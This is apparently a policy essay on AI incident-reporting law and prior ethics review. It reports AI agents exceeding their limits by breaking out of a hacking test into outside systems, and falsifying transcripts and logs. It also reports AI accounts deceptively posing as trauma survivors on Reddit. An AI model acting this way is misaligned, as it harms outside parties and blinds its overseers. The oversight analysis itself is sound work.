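The company in the example does not have to report the escape, because the first three definitions require harm and the fourth requires deception. If the model had also falsified its logs to hide the escape, it would be less clear whether the company had to report it. The exception might not apply, since a hacking test is not designed to elicit that kind of deception. But the episode would still have to demonstrate a greater risk of disaster on the scale the law describes.

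Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied the same definitions to the July break-in at Hugging Face and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report even that. They objected that a company often cannot tell whether a model deceived it until someone has investigated, and that reports are meant to uncover such facts.

California took a similar view of the break-in. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The outside investigators later found that agents had falsified transcripts, which strengthens the case that the agents deceived OpenAI, but the requirement of catastrophic risk would still be hard to meet.

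Californian legislators had earlier passed a broader definition in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill covered incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including through a model acting on its own without a user's request (AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*), so the invented escape might have qualified. Legislators narrowed its replacement, SB 53, further before passing it. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, late amendments added the words "death or bodily injury".

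The state would not tell other companies about the escape. Even when a company files a report, the report is exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but SB 53 does not mention warning other developers. From 2027, the office must produce a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed.

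Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The company could describe the escape in that summary, but SB 53 does not require it to, and these summaries are confidential too.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the company would not have to report to the state in December. It probably would not have to report in January either, because the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same four definitions as SB 53. An Illinois law also has them, according to Arnold and Llerena.

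New York has a shorter deadline of 72 hours, which starts when a company determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The company reports to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the office will produce its first yearly summary in 2028.

The original bill also covered events that had only increased the risk of critical harm, as TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* explains. The final version dropped these events, but it lets the new office consider adding reporting requirements by regulation. The office could therefore try to require reports of near misses without a new law.

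### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

Under the AI Act, companies with the most advanced general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

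The European Commission (2025) published a code of practice with more detailed rules. Companies can either follow it or show in another way that they comply with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Once a company that signs the code learns that its model was involved in an incident, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report with an analysis of the causes within 60 days after that.

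The invented escape is not a serious incident under the Act, because it harmed nobody. Under the code it comes closest to a cybersecurity breach, a category that includes cyberattacks and a model copying out its own weights, but an hour of reading public web pages is probably not serious enough to count. There is also some doubt about this category, because the Act's list of results omits cybersecurity breaches and the code gives the Act's definitions priority.

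Lawyers and commentators have disagreed even about whether the July break-in had to be reported. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considered it reportable but warned that future incidents might not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, questioned whether the Act had required OpenAI's report.

The code does cover near misses through its Model Reports. Before selling a model, a company that follows the code must explain in a Model Report why the risks are acceptable. It must update the report if something materially undermines that explanation, and one of the code's examples is a near miss involving the model "or a similar model". An escape by an unreleased model could therefore require the company to update its report on a related model already on sale. The company would have to send the update to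 the AI Office within five business days of approving it, with only the redactions that national security law requires.

But the company decides whether the escape undermined its explanation, and it only has to finish the update within a "reasonable amount of time". The public receives at most a summary, and the company may remove sensitive details from it. Other developers would probably never hear about the escape.

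### The two faults of 1999

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
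| Report due on the invented escape? | No | No | No incident report, but perhaps an updated Model Report |
| Would another company learn of it? | No | No | Probably not |
| Harm that goes unreported | Partly repaired: fines, but narrow definitions | Partly repaired: higher fines for repeat violations, but the same definitions | Repaired further: more kinds of harm and larger fines |
| Reports that stay confidential | Mostly left: anonymised yearly summary | Mostly left: anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | Mostly left: regulators can share reports, but companies see little |

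Gene-therapy researchers reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events to the NIH, breaking a rule that had few practical consequences. The new AI laws have more usable penalties. California's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, and New York's can sue for up to $3 million for a violation after the first. These are small sums for companies with billions of dollars in revenue. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

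SB 53 also protects employees who handle the most serious risks if they report violations to the attorney general. The law's list of recipients for protected reports does not include METR, whose contacts with staff were at issue in OpenAI's October dismissals.

Penalties and whistleblowers help only if the law covers the event. The NIH's rule covered any serious harm, but a cyberattack by an AI model that caused $5 million in damage and injured nobody would not meet the first three definitions in California or New York. The same attack might well count as serious harm to property in the EU.

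The state laws, like the NIH's rule, do not cover some early warnings. The NIH's rule probably did not cover the brief liver injuries in the OTC trial. OpenAI's alert of 27 June was a similar early warning, with no known harm to anyone outside the company. It closely resembled the invented escape, and probably no state law would have required a report of it.

The new laws do the least to fix the problem of confidentiality. After Gelsinger's death, the FDA could at least telephone other sponsors despite its confidentiality rules. SB 53 gives California officials no comparable procedure if they read about a dangerous escape. Arnold and Llerena want governments to have explicit power to warn vulnerable companies and, where appropriate, the public. They also note that the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if the two sides have an agreement.

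Secrecy makes it hard to check whether companies comply. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". When there are no public reports, outsiders cannot tell whether companies have had no critical incidents or have failed to report them.

### What companies disclose voluntarily

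Most of what the public knows about near misses comes from the companies, partly through system cards, the documents they publish with new models. SB 53 lets a company use a system card to meet its duty to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. The law does not require a list of near misses.

Companies sometimes describe them anyway. In 2024, OpenAI reported in the system card for its o1 model that a hacking task had failed to start because of a bug. The model found a badly configured part of the test system, used it to launch a new copy of the task and got the answer that way. Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4 also became public through a system card.

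System cards are a poor substitute for incident reports because companies publish them when they release a model, which may be months after the incident. A model that never goes on sale, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, may not get a system card.

Companies also publish accounts of individual incidents. After OpenAI admitted responsibility for the July break-in, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. SB 53 required none of these disclosures. One company's disclosure may have encouraged the others, but all three chose what to include. OpenAI's first statement left out the agents' message boards, which its employees described at a security conference in August, according to Fortune (2026).

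Other incidents came out much later. In May, OpenAI's agents took over a German-language website and used it as an improvised forum. The public learned of this in September, when Reuters reported it. On 11 September, independent security researchers published evidence that the agents had also targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. It said it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

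OpenAI had notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face attack but filed no formal report on either of these incidents, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv suggested that the company might be reading "serious incident" narrowly. That reading may be correct. Hennis argued in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (2026) that the German website incident fell below the Act's threshold. OpenAI may also have discovered some of the May events only after the July attack, and a reporting deadline has little effect until the company knows about an incident.

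In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, it announced an internal framework for reporting its models' misbehaviour faster.

European regulators went beyond voluntary disclosure. On 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on other companies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026) noted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disputed whether the AI Act covered these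 incidents at all.

### Objections to wider reporting

A detailed account of an escape could help an attacker repeat it. California's legislators justified keeping reports secret by saying that disclosure could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". AI agents can also read published accounts, as the agents in OpenAI's test did.

This is a good reason to delay publication until companies have fixed a flaw, but not to hide the flaw from everyone else who might have it. A regulator could warn other developers privately, as OpenAI warned JFrog about the flaw in its package store.

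Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Explaining why a model tried to escape may require revealing training details that competitors would like to have. But another developer could learn a lot from a short note saying that a shared package store had given isolated agents a way to communicate and reach the internet. The company could give the regulator the full analysis, and the regulator could share only the note with other developers.

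If companies had to report every small failure, officials might overlook the important ones, as the FDA's busy reviewers may have done with the OTC trial's liver results. A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Arnold and Llerena propose collecting reports on more events but requiring less information about each. A near miss might need only a brief notice or a line in a periodic report, and the regulator could request details if it saw something new. It could stop collecting reports on a type of event once researchers understood it well. The EU code already lets companies combine similar serious incidents in one report if they occur close together.

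Once incidents are reported, someone has to read the reports. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, lists how to sort incident information among the main decisions California faces. It also concludes that the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One co-author now works for the Office of Emergency Services, and another for Anthropic.

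A duty to report could also discourage companies from looking for problems. California has used OpenAI's disclosures against it in court, and a competitor might decide it is safer to investigate less. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum standards for risk assessments, so that a company cannot avoid reporting a risk by not checking for it. They would also let companies submit some information in anonymised, combined form.

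American aviation has used a similar approach since 1976. Pilots and other aviation workers can report near misses in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes the names and publishes reports in a searchable database. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly.

AI companies would be harder to keep anonymous, because only a handful train the most advanced models and competitors could often guess which one had filed a report. An agency could wait and publish several cases together, but the delay would make them less useful as warnings. Urgent warnings would have to go out separately, as the FDA's telephone calls did after Gelsinger's death.

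## Where AI testing differs from a drug trial, and what prior review costs

A duty to report incidents applies once something has gone wrong. The OTC trial also needed permission before it began, whereas AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether to start a hazardous test. Whether they should need outside approval depends on how closely such a test resembles a drug trial and how much would be lost by waiting.

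### Consent and harm to outsiders

Gelsinger signed an incomplete consent form, but he knew he was joining an experiment and could have refused. Hugging Face and its users had no chance to refuse in July 2026. This strengthens the case for outside approval, because an IRB can leave part of the decision to the volunteer, but a company that doesn't know about a test can't decide, and nobody can decide on its behalf. It also makes much of an IRB's usual work irrelevant, since there is no consent form to improve.

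The harm from a drug trial falls mostly on its participants. Gene therapy was a partial exception, and reviewers were stricter about the risks to other people. They let volunteers accept a risk of liver damage but not of passing the gene to a child, and the RAC wanted participants isolated until they stopped shedding the virus. An AI agent that reaches the internet also endangers outsiders. By the RAC's standard, a company should have to show that it can isolate the agent before the test starts.

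### Copies, logs and grades

Penn's team usually had weeks to study one result before the next infusion, whereas the message board in OpenAI's test drew about 1,200 agents within days. Rare behaviour is also more likely to appear in a larger run. If one copy of a model in a thousand would attack an outside system, and the copies act independently, a pilot run of 100 has about a 10% chance of revealing the problem and a full run of 1,200 has about a 70% chance. A small first batch would catch common faults but miss many rare ones. Agents that exchange messages, as OpenAI's did, are even harder to predict from a pilot.

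On the other hand, a company can stop every copy of an AI model at once, whereas Raper could not remove the vector from Gelsinger's liver. As long as a test stays isolated, a mistake does little harm, and the case for requiring approval in advance is weaker.

Logs further weaken the case for prior review. Weeks after the attack, METR and Redwood could still read what the agents had written, and a second team could reread the same transcripts. Good records make later review more useful, at least where someone can still repair the damage. But agents can falsify logs, as some of OpenAI's agents did.

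AI tests are harder to approve because researchers have no agreed scale for grading deception or attempts to escape. In the OTC trial, a liver enzyme reading had the same grade whoever looked at it, but a committee reviewing an AI test could argue for weeks about how dangerous a model is. It would do better to require that the test stop when an event anyone can recognise occurs, such as an agent gaining administrator control of a machine it was not given. That happened on 26 June, and such a rule would have ended the test without anyone grading the agents' intentions.

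Many of the people who best understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them. A committee of outsiders might block harmless work and approve something dangerous. This is a reason to use specialist reviewers, probably including former employees, though former employees may have ties to the companies they review.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In April 2024, the ethics committee of the University of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences received a proposal to study whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate. One of its four studies would use AI agents in online forums, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The committee considered that study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully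 with the platform's rules. A university spokesperson, quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, said such assessments were recommendations and "not legally binding".

Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* reported that the researchers did not follow the advice. From November 2024 to March 2025, they ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum banned undisclosed AI content. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 comments from 33 of these accounts. For each post, AI models wrote 16 possible replies, and another model compared them and picked the best.

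In one version of the experiment, a model first guessed a user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The researchers falsely told this model in its instructions that the users had given informed consent. In 43% of the comments, the AI claimed a personal identity or experience. One account posed as a survivor of statutory rape, and another as a trauma counsellor.

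The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. They argued that disclosure would have made it unfeasible, and said they had checked every comment for harm. In *META*, the moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) said they would have refused permission. They also said that the committee had authorised "values based arguments", and that the researchers had switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. The researchers had cited a provision for group applications, which can cover several studies before all the details are settled.

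The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It told the moderators that it could not prevent publication, that the risks were minimal and that the project had produced important insights. After a public outcry, the researchers apologised and decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and said it was sending "formal legal demands".

The university also told Swissinfo, in *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, that responsibility lay with the researchers because the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began. Yet when the researchers contacted the moderators, they said the university had approved the study and quoted an approval number. They could still use the committee's name even though, by the university's account, the committee was no longer responsible for what they did.

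The committee had identified two of the main problems from the proposal alone. But like the RAC after 1997, it lacked the power to stop a study, and nobody seems to have checked whether the researchers took its advice. Even with more authority, it might have missed other problems. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst said she would have required the moderators' permission and a chance for participants to withdraw their data afterwards. But she might not have foreseen that the AI would pose as a trauma therapist or an abuse victim. Anyone reading the AI's comments could have seen this. The researchers did read them, and like Penn's investigators, they judged for themselves what counted as harm.

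It is also hard to say how much harm the AI accounts did. Sara Gilbert, a Cornell researcher quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), worried that members would stop trusting that they were talking to people. That loss of trust would damage the whole forum, including members who never encountered an AI account. Individual consent forms would not have covered those members, so the moderators' permission was the nearest substitute for their consent.

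The University of Zurich promised stricter review and coordination with online communities. Five months later, its ethics committee's guide for applicants, *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), still allowed group applications for studies that researchers had not yet fully planned. Approval can last four years. Researchers must submit a new application for a change only if it turns a "no" on the committee's checklist into a "yes", and they judge this themselves. The guide does not mention consulting online communities, though the committee may consult them in practice.

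Other researchers have studied AI persuasion with consent. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes four experiments in which volunteers knew they were in a study but not whether they were talking to a person or an AI. An Oxford ethics committee and a board at the UK AI Security Institute approved the research. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers set up instant alerts for unsafe exchanges and warned volunteers that they might see persuasive material. Yale and Columbia deemed that study exempt. People who know they are in a study may behave differently, so these experiments do not fully replace a test on an unsuspecting public, but they weaken the Zurich team's claim that it had to deceive people who had never agreed to take part.

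### What ethics review costs

Zurich's committee had too little power to delay anyone, whereas critics of American IRBs complain that ethics review slows medical research too much. Simon Whitney, a physician, and Carl Schneider, a law professor, tried to estimate how many people die because of such delays. Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, sets out their calculation for ISIS-2, a large trial of drugs for heart attacks. American hospitals had to obtain full informed consent and British hospitals did not, and the American hospitals enrolled patients more slowly. Whitney and Schneider multiplied 19,633 patients a month by a 5.6% reduction in mortality, eight months of delay and 75% uptake of the treatment, and got about 6,500 deaths.

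Hunter, who defends ethics review, replied that researchers should obtain consent whether or not a committee makes them, so review should not be blamed for much of this delay. He also pointed out that the calculation used an unusually successful treatment, and that delaying a trial of a useless drug causes no deaths. Both are good objections. His third, that researchers work on other projects while they wait and so produce about as much research overall, is weaker. If every useful treatment arrives two months late, the patients who needed it during those months still miss it.

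Review times vary widely. Applications in New South Wales spent an average of 77 days in review in 2012, including 32 days with the researchers. *Factors influencing the time to ethics and governance approvals for clinical trials*, a survey of mostly Australian trial sites, found a median of 48 days from submission to approval. The median for the 17 phase I sites was 15 days, but the difference was no longer statistically clear after the analysis adjusted for other factors.

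Joshua Pearce, an engineer at Western University, argued in *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* that patients with fatal diseases should have more say over whether to join a trial. Min-Fu Tsan, a defender of IRBs, replied that Pearce had no data showing that IRBs delay trials, and that a newer rule requiring a single IRB for many multi-site studies had removed the old duplication of reviews. In *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”*, Pearce (2026) cited a study in which approval by a central IRB took a median of 216 days from the first call, and a project that cut review from 63 days to 18.8. Both figures indicate that review takes time, but the second also suggests that a board can save much of it by working differently.

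Pearce's moral argument does not apply to hazardous AI tests. A dying patient who joins a risky trial accepts a danger to themselves, whereas an AI company would mostly be accepting a danger to other people.

*The case against ethics review in the social sciences*, by the historian Zachary Schrag (2011), collects complaints from social scientists. Scott Atran wanted to interview failed suicide bombers to understand terrorism, but a board blocked him. Its chair was an expert in how window coatings and defrosters affect drivers. In another case, 18 committee chairs received the same proposal and responded in dramatically different ways. Schrag thinks serious harm from social science is rare with or without committees, so he argues that they shouldn't get credit for its absence.

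*Response to Schrag* (2012), a reply in the same journal, defends committees for their role in improving ethical practice. Another reply there, *Social science and ethics review* (2012), agrees with Schrag that evidence of their benefits is lacking. Such evidence is still scarce. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the US government's audit office, found that the two responsible agencies had never assessed how well IRBs protect people. The agencies have since consulted experts but have not adopted a new way to measure this protection. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* found 16 studies that discussed the quality or effectiveness of IRB decisions, but none of the studies defined those terms precisely.

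The data on costs are patchy too, with one exception. *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* (Silberman and Kahn, 2011) found that review was likely to be burdensome when several local boards had to approve the same study. No national system existed to collect better evidence. Researchers can count days of delay but not the injuries that a board prevented, so numerical comparisons will tend to make review look worse than it is.

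Schrag's charge that review is "a solution in search of a problem" applies well to a harmless AI test, but not to a hacking test with the safeguards switched off, because agents in such a test have already broken into another company.

### Did the death or the science slow gene therapy?

According to a Live Science headline, Gelsinger's death "stalled the field for a decade". The death certainly ended the Institute's clinical trials and led the NIH to tighten its rules.

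But the treatments were not ready. A panel commissioned by the NIH's director reported in December 1995 that no gene-therapy protocol had yet definitively shown a clinical benefit. The OTC vector could offer only a short-lived benefit, as RAC members had pointed out. From 2002, several children in a French trial for an immune deficiency developed leukaemia because the vector had inserted itself near a cancer-promoting gene, and regulators halted similar trials. The first gene therapy the FDA approved for an inherited disease, in 2017, used adeno-associated virus, a different vector that researchers had spent years improving. The field would probably have progressed slowly even if Gelsinger had lived, although his death must have frightened off some investors and volunteers.

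The wider crackdown on research began before Gelsinger's death in 1999. Crawford (2023) summarises Whitney's view that IRBs worked well for almost 25 years after 1974. The forum post *Astralcodexten IRB history error* dates the first wave of aggressive enforcement to 1998, when a critical report by a federal inspector general prompted officials to shut down research at several institutions. Another wave followed the death of Ellen Roche in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins in June 2001.

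If Gelsinger's death delayed gene therapy, that delay resulted from weak oversight. Halting the trial in June 1998 might have delayed one team by some months. AI companies face a similar trade-off, since the attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to pause some of its training.

### Which AI work should need approval in advance

Prior approval suits a phase I trial because the trial has a definite start, exposes people to a poorly understood danger and can do irreversible harm. Some AI work has all three features, but most does not.

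| Activity | Resemblance to a phase I trial | Approval in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking test with safeguards off and any route to an outside network | Close, but the people at risk have not consented | Yes |
| Restart after agents have broken out | Close; like the next infusion after a Grade III toxicity | Yes, from someone outside the team |
| First internal use of a much more capable agent with wide access | Close; like the first dose in a new cohort | Yes, beginning with a few copies |
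| Secret experiment on the public | Close, but without consent | Yes, and the decision should be binding |
| Training in which a capable model uses tools | Partial; the danger can emerge during the run | For the set-up, followed by live monitoring |
| Public release | Closer to putting a drug on sale | Yes, above a threshold of dangerous capability |
| Persuasion study with informed volunteers | Partial; usually low risk | Often exempt, with monitoring |
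| Question-and-answer test on an isolated computer | Weak | No; spot checks of the logs |
| Study of existing logs or a model's internal workings | Very weak | No |

The exemptions would also protect people. Schrag quotes Jerry Menikoff, a federal official, who pointed out that reviewers who spend time on one protocol have less time for others. If AI companies needed permission for every routine test, reviewers might become as overloaded as Penn's boards and give dangerous tests no more attention than Wilson's letters received.

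Companies could also get approval for a class of similar tests. Schrag describes Lisa Rasmussen's proposal to exempt researchers from committee review if they follow a template for low-risk research. Zurich's group applications show how such approvals can go wrong if researchers decide for themselves whether a change matters. An AI template would need limits that an outsider can check, such as which model the company may test, how many copies it may run and which networks those copies can reach. Adding a package store with internet access would then require new approval, even if the team considered it harmless.

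The delay could be tolerable if few tests needed approval. The 15-day median for phase I sites is about as long as OpenAI's two-week pause in training. But a 216-day delay would be far too long in an industry where only a few months separate the leading companies. The reviewers would have to be specialists who could meet at short notice, unlike the Zurich committee, which meets about every two months. Each test should also need only one approval, since the best evidence of wasted effort in medical review comes from cases where several boards reviewed the same study.
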